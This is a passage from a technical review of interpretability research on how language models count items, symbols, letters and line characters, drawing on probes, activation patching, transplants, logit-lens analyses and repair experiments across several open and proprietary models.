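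Fitting a separate readout at each position rules out the position index as the source of the count. But the first block's vector may still contain only proportions, because each readout can multiply a proportion by its own position to get a count. In that case, a later layer would also need the position to turn the proportions into counts.

The second block contains more than proportions. A single linear readout of its normalized output recovered X at positions from 16 to 100 with an R² of 0.994 to 0.999. If that output contained only X divided by the position, the best single formula would have an R² of about 0.78, assuming equally likely symbols and evenly spread positions. Under the same assumptions, X has a standard deviation of about 5.4, so the typical error is 0.42 at an R² of 0.994 and 0.17 at 0.999. With normally distributed errors, about 77% of predictions would round to the right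 integer at the lower R² and more than 99% at the higher.

To test whether the model uses this information, Zhang and Li looked for the direction in the first layer's attention output that corresponds to a higher X, with the other quantities held constant. When they pushed the vector along this direction, the predicted Z rose at a b, fell at a b⁻¹, and changed much less at an a or a⁻¹, as the rule for Z requires. Pushing at two positions at once changed Z by roughly the sum of the separate changes, and the largest deviation in 18 comparisons was 0.30. The count therefore affects the output, but the size of the effect varied between positions and models, so a push of one unit did not always act as exactly one more a.

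Training gave these models a correct answer at every position, which strongly favored keeping a count. Language models learn mostly from ordinary text, where an exact count rarely helps predict the next word.

### Readouts from six language models

Dai and Fan looked for a count in six open-weight models with 20 to 120 billion parameters and 24 to 80 layers. The models had to answer immediately, without reasoning. For each model, Dai and Fan saved the vector at the last token of the prompt at four depths and fitted a linear readout on the list lengths that the model counts reliably.

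Across six models, the best early-layer readouts gave the right integer in 69% to 96% of cases. In three of the models, the readout's accuracy was within seven percentage points of the model's own, measured by the first token of its answer. In the other three, the readout was more accurate than the model by 19 to 38 points. By the last layer, the readout's accuracy had dropped by 20 to 50 points in every model, because late layers replace the count with the information needed to write an answer. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) describes miscounting as a routing failure.

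The readout's errors are deterministic, because a given prompt always produces the same vector for the same count. Neighbouring counts had almost the same error, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.99. Dai and Fan compare this to an analog accumulator, a quantity that grows smoothly instead of in clean steps. But the same errors would occur if the vectors for successive counts lay along a curve, since a linear readout would miss the curve first on one side and then on the other. In that case, a nonlinear readout might recover the count more exactly.

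Probes for the last digit also suggest that the early layers represent the count on a smooth scale. In those layers, the probes returned a neighbouring digit in 27% to 79% of cases, such as 6 or 8 for a count of 37. In the second half of the network, they read the last digit correctly in 61% to 85% of cases in three models and 33% to 42% in OpenAI's two gpt-oss models. With shuffled counts, they reached at most 22%. The models thus seem to convert a magnitude into digits through successive layers. However, in the two models where Dai and Fan found the strongest digit code, editing it at that depth did not change the answer.

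Dai and Fan then applied the readouts to lists longer than each model's counting capacity. Below that limit, the readout rose by one per item because they had fitted it to do so. Just above the limit, the earliest readout rose by only 0.32 to 0.51 per item in five models and by 0.06 in gpt-oss-20b. The last-layer readout fell by 0.33 to 1.69 per added item. No layer gave the exact count in more than 11% of cases.

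This doesn't prove that the exact count is gone, because the formula was fitted to shorter lists. Ait Hou and colleagues' readout also failed outside its fitting range. Past the limit, the models' own answers were right more often than the readouts, so the vectors must contain some information that the formula misses.

### Mixed lists

Dai and Fan's readouts from uniform lists could all be measuring length. On their mixed lists, a readout of length alone should predict the count poorly. The count was still readable, with an R² of 0.70 to 0.99, and the length was also readable, with an R² of 0.37 to 1.00. The models therefore represent the count separately from the length.

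The cosines between the two readout directions ranged from 0.01 to 0.42, or angles of about 89 to 65 degrees, so the directions were much closer to orthogonal in some models than in others. Small cosines alone are weak evidence of separation, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always nearly orthogonal. The count readout's success on lists of varying length is stronger evidence.

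But the count on these lists was far from exact. Even when Dai and Fan fitted the readout directly on the mixed lists, it gave the right integer in only 19% to 29% of cases and was within one item in 43% to 86%. The models answered correctly in 10% to 48% of cases, although every count was well within the range they handle on uniform lists.

Part of the precision on uniform lists may therefore come from length. The mixed lists are also harder because the model has to pick out the targets before it can count them. An attention head that gives distractors a little weight would make the count less precise, even if the model could count perfectly once it had selected the right items. The experiment shows that the models have a separate estimate of the count, but it can't show how much of the error comes from selection and how much from counting.

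### Changing the count inside the model

Dai and Fan clamped the model's activation along their fitted direction at the last prompt token, and the answers did not change. But that direction accounts for only 3% to 9% of the squared difference between the vectors for two counts, so a later layer could read the count from the rest. The model may also have already collected the count from the item tokens.

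To test the item tokens, they changed the vectors there instead. From a chosen item onwards, they replaced the part of each vector that varies with the count by the corresponding part from an item up to eight places earlier or later. If the answer followed the edit completely, it would change by one for each place. The table gives the actual change for the most responsive layers:

| Model | Layer | Change in answer per place | Random shift of the same size | Edit at last prompt token only |
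|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 11 of 24 | 0.43 | −0.07 | −0.01 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 17 of 24 | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 17 of 36 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 14 of 30 | 0.52 | −0.24 | 0.00 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 12 of 52 | 0.07 | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 19 of 40 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19 of 80 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The shift had hardly any effect in the last three models, but Dai and Fan tried only four layers in each and may have missed the right one. Past the capacity limit, the shift had almost no effect in any model.

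This experiment does not separate count from position, because on a uniform list an item three places later has both a higher count and a higher index. Dai and Fan's edit was also broad, replacing a part that contains 64% to 99.9% of the variation among the item vectors.

Their transplants provide better evidence. Suppose one list has 20 items and a donor list has 30. They copy the vectors of the donor's last few items over those of the shorter list, add five new items, and ask for the total. A model that continues from the transplanted vectors should answer 35, while a model that counts the text again should answer 25. On test pairs that they had not used to choose the procedure, the results were:

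| Model | Items copied | First layer copied | Exactly the predicted count |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 8 | 8 | 10 of 13 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 12 | 8 | 9 of 20 |
| gpt-oss-120b | – | 5 | 7 of 18 |

(For gpt-oss-120b, the number of items copied was between 8 and 12.)

In gpt-oss-20b, 12 of the 13 answers were within one item of the prediction. Writing the model's own vectors back in changed none of its answers. Dai and Fan also separated count from index by using donors with the same count but different padding, which shifts the items' indices. The answer stayed the same in all eight cases. The transplanted vectors therefore encode either the count or the distance from the start of the list, which can't be distinguished using uniform lists.

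Position still affected how well the transplant worked. In a further test, padding that brought the positions of the two lists closer together restored the exact count in 7 of 11 cases. Gemma was right in all nine cases where the transplanted count was no higher than the one it replaced, but was off by one to several items when the transplanted count was higher.

In gpt-oss-20b, copying only one, two or four items had no effect, and copying eight items worked only if the copying began by layer 8. The model appears to recompute the running count from the states of several recent items. These results rule out a count stored in a single vector that the model reads and increases by one at each item.

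The same kind of transplant also changed Gemma's answers in a task without counting, where it had to track objects that swap places. After the edit, Gemma gave the location from the donor's history in 28% to 59% of the relevant questions, compared with 13% to 39% after a sham edit. The recent tokens may therefore carry a general summary of what has happened so far that includes the count.

### A counter that follows items and commas

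In *Understanding Counting Mechanisms in Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, Hasani, Izadi and colleagues (2025) studied much shorter lists, mainly of one to nine items in Qwen2.5 7B. They used the model itself, rather than a fitted probe, to decode its vectors. Their method, CountScope, copies one list token's vectors into a placeholder in a short new question about how many items there are. The model's answer gives the count that the copied vectors contain. This avoids a problem with fitted probes, which may find a form of the count that the model can't use.

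In lists of identical items, the vectors of the *n*th item gave the answer *n* with a probability of nearly 1 up to the fifth item and at least 0.84 up to the ninth. In lists of different items, the probability of the right number was 0.69 for the fourth item, 0.26 for the sixth and 0.12 for the ninth, and from the sixth item on the most likely answer was 5. By these figures, the items themselves hardly carry an exact count beyond five when they differ, though Hasani and colleagues describe the pattern for different items as slightly weaker.

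The commas carried the count much better. In lists of different items, each comma from the second to the eighth gave the number of the next item (3 for the second comma, 9 for the eighth), always with a probability of at least 0.90. When Hasani and colleagues replaced the vectors of all the commas with those of the first one, performance fell by 0.75 for identical items and by 0.97 for different ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. Such a large edit could disrupt the model in other ways, but the result fits Dai and Fan's finding that changing the separator can sharply reduce a model's counting capacity.

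To test whether the counter goes up item by item, Hasani and colleagues joined two lists inside the model. For example, with a source list of six items and a target list of five, they would replace the vectors of the target's first two items with those of the source's last two. If the model counts on from the replaced items, the third item becomes number 7 and the total is 6 + 5 − 2 = 9. They measured how far the probabilities moved from the original answer to the predicted one, where 1 is a complete change. The score was 0.90 when they replaced two items and 0.71 for three, but only 0.23 for one, and a single item was not enough in Dai and Fan's transplants either.

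These scores come from prompts in which the question precedes the list. When the question followed the list, the scores were between 0.10 and 0.16. Because of the causal mask, a question that comes later can't affect how the model processes the items. The evidence for a counter that updates with each item is therefore strong only when the question comes first.

Lists with several kinds of items show that the counter doesn't simply follow the index. In a list of two apples, three oranges and four more apples, the last apple is the ninth item and the sixth apple, but only the fourth in its group. CountScope usually returned 4, the size of the last group. This separates the count from list length, but it also means that the counter gives the wrong total for apples. When only one other item interrupted the apples, the count continued instead of restarting.

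The model's final answer doesn't always come from the last item either. Hasani and colleagues exchanged the last items of two lists of different lengths. When a list received an item from a longer list, the model tended to give the longer list's count. When a list received an item from a shorter one, the model tended to give the receiving list's own count minus one, as if it had ignored the new item and used the highest count left in the context. The scores for this pattern were 0.25 and 0.54 for a single item when the question came first, so it is only a tendency.

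Within the range from one to nine, the counts also behave somewhat like points on a line. For example, adding the average difference between the vectors of third and sixth items to the vector of a third item shifts the answer towards what it would be for a sixth item. The scores were 0.60 to 0.85 for shifts of one to four places. This edit may work because, unlike the clamp at the last prompt token, it adds the whole average difference and does so at an item token.

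### Larger counts and split lists

Hasani and colleagues found that small counts appear in earlier layers than large ones. In Qwen2.5 7B, which has 28 layers, the counts from 1 to 9 became readable one after another between about layer 5 and layer 16. The vectors for larger counts were also closer together, and Shaffy and colleagues found the same in Qwen3-4B. The anchor formula predicts this closer spacing, but not that larger counts appear in later layers.

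In a later paper, Hasani, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Large-Scale Counting in LLMs through a System-2 Strategy*, conclude that depth limits how far a model can count. They tested whether splitting a long list into short parts avoids this limit. A vertical bar marks the end of each part, and the prompt tells the model to write down the count of each part and then add them up. The parts had 6 to 9 items for the three smaller models and 15 to 25 for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The share of exact answers was:

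| Model | Total items | Whole list, answer only | Whole list, with steps | Split list, answer only | Split list, with steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 31–40 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3 8B | 31–40 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.38 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31–40 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4o | 91–100 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.86 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91–100 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.91 |

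For most models, neither splitting the list nor writing out steps helped much without the other. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained from each separately, possibly because it reasons before it answers even when the prompt doesn't ask for steps. A version of Qwen2.5 trained for mathematics was a clearer exception. On split lists of 41 to 50 items, it was right 75% of the time without written steps and 52% with them.

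CountScope suggests why splitting alone usually fails. In Qwen2.5 7B, the internal count restarts after each bar, so the last comma in each part encodes the number of items in that part, and no token encodes the total. When the models had to answer immediately, they sometimes gave the size of the largest part. These answers made up 13% of Qwen2.5 7B's errors and 43.6% of Llama 3 8B's on split lists of 11 to 30 items.

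Written steps let the model record the count for each part of a list before it starts the next. To check that the total comes from these written counts, Hasani and colleagues swapped the vectors for one count between two answers. In their example, one answer contains the counts 7, 4 and 8, and the other contains 5, 6 and 3. Swapping the vectors for the second count changes the totals from 19 and 14 to 21 and 12. The model therefore adds up the values stored at the written steps instead of counting the list again.

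The bars also help with a problem that Dai and Fan identified in reasoning about uniform lists, where a model can't tell which item a note refers to. With the bars, a note about "part 3" refers to a recognizable place in the input. This supports their explanation and shows that reasoning can raise the limit if someone first divides the list into suitable parts.

Counting the short parts was still the main source of error. Qwen2.5 7B added up its written counts correctly 86% of the time, but its accuracy on the counts was only 53%. The overall accuracy of 51% suggests that the 53% refers to lists in which every part is counted correctly. If so, and if a typical list has four parts, the model counts each part of 6 to 9 items correctly about 85% of the time. Splitting keeps each count within a range where the model does well but still makes errors.

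The claim that depth sets the limit is less well supported. In this comparison, the models with more layers also have more parameters and were trained differently. In Dai and Fan's experiments, Llama 3.3 70B, which has 80 layers, gave exact answers for only about 30 different counts, while Gemma 4 26B, which has 30 layers, did so for about 75. In theory, even a single attention layer can count exactly up to a fixed length, so a model doesn't need another layer for each additional item. The order in which small and large counts appear may reflect what Qwen2.5 7B learned to do rather than a limit of the architecture.

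### A scale that is exact only within a range

The evidence from these models suggests that they don't have an exact register that goes up by one for every item. Such a register should work as well at 50 items as at 5, and as well with a section sign as with a comma, but the models' internal counts lose precision as they grow, depend on the separators and restart when a group ends. Copying a count from one list to another also requires the vectors of several items.

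A graded internal magnitude, similar to a person's estimate of the size of a crowd, would fit the smooth errors and the confusion between neighbouring digits. But it wouldn't by itself explain why exact answers stop so abruptly. If the typical error grew in proportion to the count, accuracy would fall from 80% to 20% over a fivefold increase in length, but the observed fall takes place over a tenth of the counting capacity.

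The evidence fits better with a smooth scale that matches the integers only within a limited range. Suppose the internal value rises by one per item up to 50 and by 0.4 per item after that. At 51 items the value is 50.4, which rounds to 50, and every longer list is also undercounted. A smooth scale can therefore produce a sudden change from right to wrong answers. Dai and Fan measured slopes of 0.32 to 0.51 just past the limit in five models, which are small enough to have this effect. This explanation is tentative, because the slopes come from readouts fitted on shorter lists and the models don't take their answers directly from those readouts.

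The range of exact counts also depends on the task. Zhang and Li's small transformers had exact symbol counts at all three positions tested, up to the full training length of 100. In Qwen2.5 7B, counts read from the vectors of identical items were nearly exact up to nine. On Dai and Fan's mixed lists, every linear readout was exact in less than a third of cases, although the same models could handle counts that small on uniform lists. A model that counts 40 identical items correctly may therefore have only an estimate of how often one word occurs in a list of 40.

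## Why do models answer wrongly when the right count can be read inside them?

Language models may hold a reliable count only over a limited range, but they also give wrong answers within that range. Linear probes often recover the right number from a model's internal state on prompts the model answers wrongly. Researchers disagree about why this happens. A late layer might replace the count with another number, the output layer might fail to read it, or the count might not reach the position where the model answers in a usable form. The probe could also be recovering information that the model never uses as a count.

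### A late layer that writes a fixed number

In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, Venkatesh asked five small chat models how often "apple" appears in a list of ten apples separated by spaces. Each "apple" is one token. Qwen2.5 3B and 7B answered 10, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2.5 1.5B answered 8, and Llama 3.2 3B answered 14.

Venkatesh used the logit lens to find where the wrong number arises. This method applies the model's output layer to the vectors of earlier layers to see which token scores highest. In Llama 1B, the top-scoring number was 12 before layer 14 of 16, still 12 after that layer's attention, and 8 after its MLP. In Llama 3B, the MLP in layer 26 of 28 changed 10 to 14, and in Qwen2.5 1.5B, the MLP in layer 24 of 28 set the answer to 8. These layers are 85% to 93% of the way through the network. Venkatesh concludes that an MLP overwrites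 a correctly encoded count with a fixed wrong answer.

The evidence that the count was correct before this point comes from probes on only 13 prompts, one for each count from 3 to 15. A formula fitted on 12 of the prompts predicts the count for the thirteenth. Its R² was 0.997 at layer 14 of Llama 1B and 0.95 at layer 26 of Llama 3B. The counts have a standard deviation of 3.7, so the typical errors are about 0.2 apples for the 1B model and 0.8 for the 3B model. If the errors are normally distributed, the prediction would round to the right integer 98% of the time for the 1B model but only 45% for the 3B model. Every list also has as many tokens as apples, so both probes may be detecting the list's length.

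As a control, Venkatesh reports an R² of −0.17 at the embedding layer, before any attention. But the prompt always ends with the same token, so all 13 embedding vectors are identical, and the best prediction for each count is the mean of the other 12. This always gives an R² of 1 − (13/12)² = −0.17. The control confirms that a constant vector contains no count, but it doesn't test the probe.

The logit lens doesn't show a correct count for the MLP to overwrite. In Llama 1B, the number favoured at the input to layer 14 was 12 for every tested list of 8 to 15 apples. In Llama 3B, the number favoured at the input to layer 26 was 10 for lists of 10, 11 and 12. Venkatesh takes this as evidence that the MLP responds to the format rather than the length. The number the output layer would decode from the vector had already stopped following the count by then, so the probe must be using some other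 part of the vector.

The ablations test the MLP's role more directly. Venkatesh set the MLP's output to zero in both Llama models. In the 3B model, he also tried replacing it with its average on lists of different words. The models then answered:

| Apples | 1B, unchanged | 1B, layer 14 set to zero | 3B, layer 26 set to zero | 3B, layer 26 set to the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
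| 9 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| 10 | 8 | 8 | 14 | 11 |
| 11 | 8 | 8 | 10 | 11 |
| 12 | 8 | 16 | 14 | 13 |
| 15 | 8 | 16 | 14 | 14 |

In Llama 1B, removing the MLP changed some of the errors but corrected none. The model still answered 8 on the ten-apples prompt, and its answer for eight apples went from right to wrong. The last column supports overwriting better, since three of the six answers are exactly right and the others are off by one. The inserted average is the same for every list, so the differences between these answers must come from the rest of the network. Llama 3B therefore seems to have a usable estimate of the count that its layer 26 MLP normally obscures.

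The error also depends on the wording. Llama 3B answered 10 when commas, line breaks or vertical bars separated the apples, or when the question began with "how many". With the "how many" wording, the layer 26 MLP still favoured 14 over 10, though less strongly, so its contribution alone doesn't determine the answer. The wrong answer also changes with the number of apples. With 35 to 40 apples, Llama 3B gave answers above 40.

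Qwen2.5 3B answered 10 for a list of ten apples, and still answered 10 when a banana replaced one of them. It may have reported the length of the list, so a correct answer on the first list doesn't guarantee that a model counts apples.

### Count directions and digit rows

In *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, Garcia attributes the wrong answers to the output layer. A digit's logit is the dot product of the final vector with that digit's output row, so it stays the same if the count changes the vector only at right angles to the row. Garcia fitted probes for the number of cats in a passage and compared their directions with the output rows for number tokens. In Qwen3-8B, the average absolute cosine was 0.016, compared with 0.013 for random directions. A probe for the token the model was about to write had a cosine of 0.115.

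The output layer could still read the count when the cosine is small, because the effect on a logit also depends on the length of the row and how far the vector moves. The digit rows have an average length of 1.455, so if one more cat moved the vector by 20 units along a direction with a cosine of 0.03, the digit's logit would rise by about 0.9, which more than doubles its odds. A regression probe's direction can also differ from the direction the vectors move as the count rises. When Garcia measured that movement from differences between average vectors, the cosine was 0.038, about three times the random value.

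A more serious problem is that the cosines are just as small when the model counts well. Qwen3-8B gave the right number on 88.7% of 540 prompts in everyday language and chat format, and the average cosine was 0.015. Near-orthogonality alone therefore can't cause the failure.

Garcia also tried to repair the model. One repair retrains only the nine output rows for the digits 1 to 9. Another uses LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them, in this case to the matrices that produce attention queries and values. The accuracies on counts from 1 to 9 were as follows:

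| Change to Qwen3-8B | Trained parameters | Next token, digits only | Next token, full vocabulary | Free generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 13.7% | 0.0% | 7.2% |
| Nine digit rows | 36,864 | 60.7% | 60.3% | 0.0% |
| LoRA on queries and values | 7.67 million | 96.0% | 91.7% | 83.1% |

(The LoRA figure for free generation is an average over five runs on a mixture of counting and addition, ranging from 71.5% to 89.0%. Three runs on cat-counting alone reached 94.5% to 97.0%.)

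On all 600 prompts, the unmodified model's most likely next token was a non-digit, such as a space, a line break or a punctuation mark. Tripling the length of the digit rows without changing their direction raised full-vocabulary accuracy from 0% to 26.5%, about the same as when only digits were allowed in that experiment. So the model fails partly because it doesn't start its answer with a number, whatever it has computed about the cats.

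The nine-row repair doesn't solve this problem. In a related test of free generation, the repaired model wrote no digit in its first eight tokens on any prompt. When Garcia allowed only digits during generation, accuracy was 59.2%. He presents the repair as a diagnosis of the output layer, not a fix for ordinary use.

Retraining nine rows of the output layer amounts to fitting a new nine-way linear classifier to the final vector, so the repair is itself a probe. Its success shows that the vector contains information about the count, but not that the original rows caused the error. Garcia attributes the repair's limited accuracy of 60.7% to competition from the rest of the vocabulary, but that figure comes from a test that allows only digits. In a separate check, a logistic-regression classifier on the final layer's vectors got every digit right. That classifier has almost the same form as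 the nine retrained rows, so the training procedure or the prompts probably limited the repair's accuracy, not the output layer.

The LoRA result suggests that the fault lies before the output rows, because LoRA restores counting without changing any of them. The existing rows can produce the right digit if they receive a suitable vector. Garcia found that LoRA barely changed how the probe's direction at layer 2 relates to the digit rows. At the last layer, it raised the probe's R² from 0.974 to 0.998 and improved the correct digit's median vocabulary rank from about 56,000 to 1. He describes this as better routing of the count through attention.

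However, the improvement isn't specific to attention. With one training run each, LoRA on only the feed-forward layers reached 96.0% in free generation, while LoRA on queries and values reached 63.5%. Any of these changes could also teach the model to answer immediately with a digit, or improve the count itself. The experiments suggest that the problem is before the output layer rather than in the nine rows, but they don't establish that attention fails to pass on a finished count.

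### Item positions and the answering token

Garcia's headline R² of 0.997 comes from vectors averaged over the places where the passage mentions a cat. Comparing this result with the model's answers is unfair to the model, which has to answer from the last token. Computing the average requires someone to mark which tokens are cats first, which is part of the task. A probe can also recover the total from the average even if that total never reached the last token. Suppose the vectors of five cats contain the running numbers 1 to 5. Their average is 3, and in general the average for *n* cats is (*n* + 1)/2, so a linear probe can double it and subtract 1 to get *n*.

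Garcia also ran the more relevant test, fitting a probe at the last token. At layer 2, the probe's rounded prediction was correct 96.0% of the time for counts from 1 to 9, with an average error of 0.18. The prompts varied in length, number of cats and number of other animals, so length alone would poorly predict the count. For these short passages, the last token contains a nearly exact count, but a later layer could still be unable to use it in that form.

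The loss of count information by the last token is clearer for letters. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta and colleagues gave models prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is", with correct answers from 1 to 3. They trained linear classifiers at several positions to predict how often the letter occurs. In Qwen2.5 3B, accuracy was above 90% in the early layers for individual tokens and mostly above 80% at the last token of the word, but it stayed below 80% in every layer at the last token of the prompt. The model therefore has considerable information about letter counts, but less of it is available at the token where it answers than at the word itself.

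Datta and colleagues didn't use random-label control tasks, arguing that they are unnecessary because no word or token appears in both the training and the test data. This prevents a classifier from memorizing the count for each word, but it could still learn to infer the count from separate features, such as whether the word contains the letter and how long the word is. An accuracy of 80% also means one wrong count in five, even though the range of counts is tiny.

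Datta and colleagues then used the logit lens to track the difference between the probability of the model's wrong answer and that of the correct one. The last layer raised the probability of the model's habitual answer by about 30% in Qwen2.5 3B and 7% in Llama 3.2 3B. Nearly all of the suppression in Llama came from the last MLP, while in Qwen the last attention layer and the last two MLPs all contributed. They found similar patterns in models with up to 9 billion parameters and after instruction tuning.

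The choice of prompts partly guarantees this result. The measurement covers only prompts that the model gets wrong, so the wrong answer must end up more probable than the correct one. If neither is likely in the middle layers, the difference has to grow in later layers, whether or not there was a correct answer to suppress.

Activation patching gives some independent evidence that a late component harms the answer. Datta and colleagues ran a prompt with a changed word or letter and copied in parts of the activations from the original prompt. In Qwen2.5 3B, copying the activations of one attention head in the last layer moved the model away from the original answer by 10% to 15% of the difference between the two prompts. They found no single head that carries the letter count to the end, and they didn't test whether removing the late components would correct the answers.

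### Odd list lengths

Ait Hou and colleagues tested whether different models make the same mistakes. They gave seven chat models the same 1,300 lists of 3 to 15 items and asked for the number of items. Qwen2.5 32B had an unusual pattern on lists of common words. Its accuracy and that of a last-layer probe, in percent, were:

| List length | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
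| Model | 85 | 65 | 100 | 5 | 75 | 25 | 85 | 0 |
| Probe | 98 | 98 | 93 | 85 | 75 | 85 | 88 | 93 |

The model usually answered 12 for lists of 11 and 14 for lists of 15. A count that only became less precise with length couldn't produce this pattern, because lists of 14 would then be harder than lists of 11. The probe's accuracy has no matching drop at odd lengths. This is good evidence that the error arises when the model turns its estimate into an answer. The probe may be reading the list's length in tokens rather than counting words, but these words are mostly single tokens, so that length would be enough to give the right answer.

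Other models failed differently. The second column of the table below gives accuracy at lengths 10, 12 and 14 minus accuracy at 11, 13 and 15, over all types of list. The other two columns cover only lists of common words.

| Model | Even minus odd, in points | Model accuracy | Probe accuracy when the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 40 | 70.4% | 85.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 39 | 40.2% | 93.3% |
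| Qwen2.5 14B | 36 | 57.5% | 89.1% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 24 | 39.2% | 90.2% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 10 | 88.7% | 86.4% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 5 | 30.2% | 95.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −24 | 46.5% | 96.4% |

OLMo concentrated its errors on a few mid-sized numbers, and Llama's errors were nearly always too low. Errors can differ even within a model family. Gemma 2 9B lacked the larger Gemma's preference for even numbers and did better at odd lengths. Tokenization doesn't explain the errors either, since all seven models counted random strings more accurately than common words, even though the strings had about four times as many tokens per item.

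Ait Hou and colleagues also looked for a late MLP that they could correct. Reversing one MLP's output and halving its size fixed 20% of the odd-length errors in Qwen2.5 32B and 25% in the 14B model, but only 5.5% in Gemma 2 27B. An earlier test on eight errors had suggested 69% for Gemma, because they had used the same eight errors to choose the best layer. In Qwen2.5 32B, the change fixed 84 answers but broke 182. Their rule for predicting which models would benefit failed on the first new model, Mistral Small 24B, where they expected almost no effect and found 28%.

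Pushing the final token's vector towards the average for the correct count fixed 28% to 43% of the errors in the three models. In Gemma, however, accuracy on lists that it had previously counted correctly fell from 100% to 35%. The probe's number was right, but Ait Hou and colleagues found no effect on the models' answers when they changed the vector only along the probe's direction, setting the value it reads to the correct count.

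Prompting the models to enumerate the items before giving the total worked much better. Qwen2.5 32B and Gemma 2 27B were then right in 98% to 100% of cases at both even and odd lengths, and OLMo was right in 100% at even lengths and 97% at odd ones. Free reasoning isn't equivalent to enumeration, because R1-Distill-Qwen-32B reasons before it answers and still had a 39-point gap.

The success of enumeration doesn't show whether a late layer causes the direct answer to fail, because a model that has written "11" beside the last item can copy that number without using its earlier internal count.

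The researchers couldn't find where the preferred wrong numbers come from. The even-number preference already existed in the Qwen base models and grew with instruction tuning, from 47 to 77 points in the 32B model on common words. In OLMo, the concentration on mid-sized numbers appeared mainly in the later stages of training. The frequency of each integer in a sample of OLMo's training text didn't explain the model's errors on lists of eight or more items.

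### Does the model know the count?

Garcia says that the model "knows the count". The video models in *RepProbe* provide a strong argument for this. The probe reads the same final vector as the output layer and needs no ability the output layer lacks. Yet when the models had to choose among the words "one" to "twenty", Qwen3-VL settled on "fifteen" and Cosmos-Reason2 on "eighteen".

This argument shows that some linear output layer could produce the count. But the model has only the weights it acquired in training, and a number that those weights don't use has no effect on the answer. A probe's formula is fitted separately, using the correct counts, so its result shouldn't be called the model's knowledge.

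Interventions have given mixed evidence on whether models know the right count when they answer wrongly. Ait Hou and colleagues corrected the probe's value, but this had no effect, and Dai and Fan's clamp at the last prompt token also failed. These failures don't rule out that the model uses another copy of the count. Venkatesh replaced the MLP output in Llama 3B, which brought the answers close to the right counts without any training on counting. This result better supports the claim that the model knows the count, but he tried the method on only six lists in one model.

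Llama 3B can answer 10 for ten apples when the question begins with "how many", so it has some way to get the right number. This doesn't prove that it had that number available when it answered 14 to a different wording, since changing the question can change the calculation from the start.

These studies use small counts, which makes exact answers easy. If an estimate's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2% of the count, it rounds to the right number about 99% of the time at 10 items but only 20% of the time at 100. The probes of Venkatesh and of Ait Hou and colleagues stop at 15, and the models tested by Datta and colleagues had to choose among 1, 2 and 3. Garcia extended his test to counts from 10 to 20 and got 100% accuracy by adding the probe's result to the model's logits. This rules out a limit at single digits but gives little evidence about lists of 50 or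 100.

Errors in the late layers can't fully explain wrong answers on longer lists. Past a model's counting capacity, Dai and Fan's readouts fell behind the true count even in the early layers, so a late layer may have no exact count to overwrite. Answers that stay exactly 100 too low as the list grows still follow its length, so an MLP that writes the same number for every list wouldn't explain them either.

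## How does a model track the characters written since the last line break?

Emails, source code and scanned documents often have lines of a fixed maximum width. To model such text, a language model has to predict a line break whenever the next word would exceed the limit. This requires a running count of characters, but the model receives only tokens, which can stand for one character or for ten.

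The most detailed study of this task is *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025). It traces how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku estimates the character count and uses it to break lines.

### One line by hand

One of their examples has a width of 50 characters. The last line begins "element with atomic number 13, also called", and the two lines before it have 49 and 47 characters. If each word includes the space before it, the running count is:

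| Word | element | with | atomic | number | 13, | also | called |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Characters added | 7 | 5 | 7 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| Running count | 7 | 12 | 19 | 26 | 30 | 35 | 42 |

The line has 42 characters and a limit of 50, which leaves room for eight more. The next word is "aluminum", which needs nine with its space and would bring the line to 51, so the model should predict a line break. In a second version, the atomic number is 50, so the next word is "tin", which fits because it brings the line to only 46.

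The text never states the line width, but the 49-character line shows that it is at least 49. The next word, "the", would have made that line 53 characters long, so the width is at most 52. "Aluminum" would still fit at a width of 51 or 52, so these lines alone don't determine whether the break comes before it, even for a model that counts perfectly.

Gurnee and colleagues also wrapped a large collection of prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, Haiku predicted the breaks in the right places with high probability at every width.

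### Adding up token lengths

The token embeddings already contain information about each token's length in characters. When Gurnee and colleagues averaged the embeddings of all tokens of the same length, the averages for lengths 1 to 14 lay roughly on a circle.

The model then has to add up these lengths using attention, which only computes averages. Gurnee and colleagues describe an idealized head that does this by giving every token since the last line break a fixed weight, such as 0.1, and giving the break the rest. The break's value is zero, and each other token's value is its length. After "element with atomic", the output is 0.1 × (7 + 5 + 7) = 1.9, a tenth of the running count. After ten tokens the break has no weight left, so longer lines require several heads.

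The line break is the anchor token here, but its score can't stay fixed. To keep every other token's weight at 0.1, the break must have ten times the weight of one token at the start, nine times after the first token, eight times after the second, and so on. The head's scores therefore already have to reflect roughly how many tokens have passed.

Haiku's actual heads are less precise. One head in the first layer attends to the line break for about four tokens, then spreads its attention over the previous four to eight. While it attends to the break, it pushes the estimate towards 5 to 20 characters. Afterwards, it pushes the estimate towards 40, which is about right for eight tokens of five characters, and adjusts it down if those tokens are short or up if they are long. Other heads switch at other points in the line.

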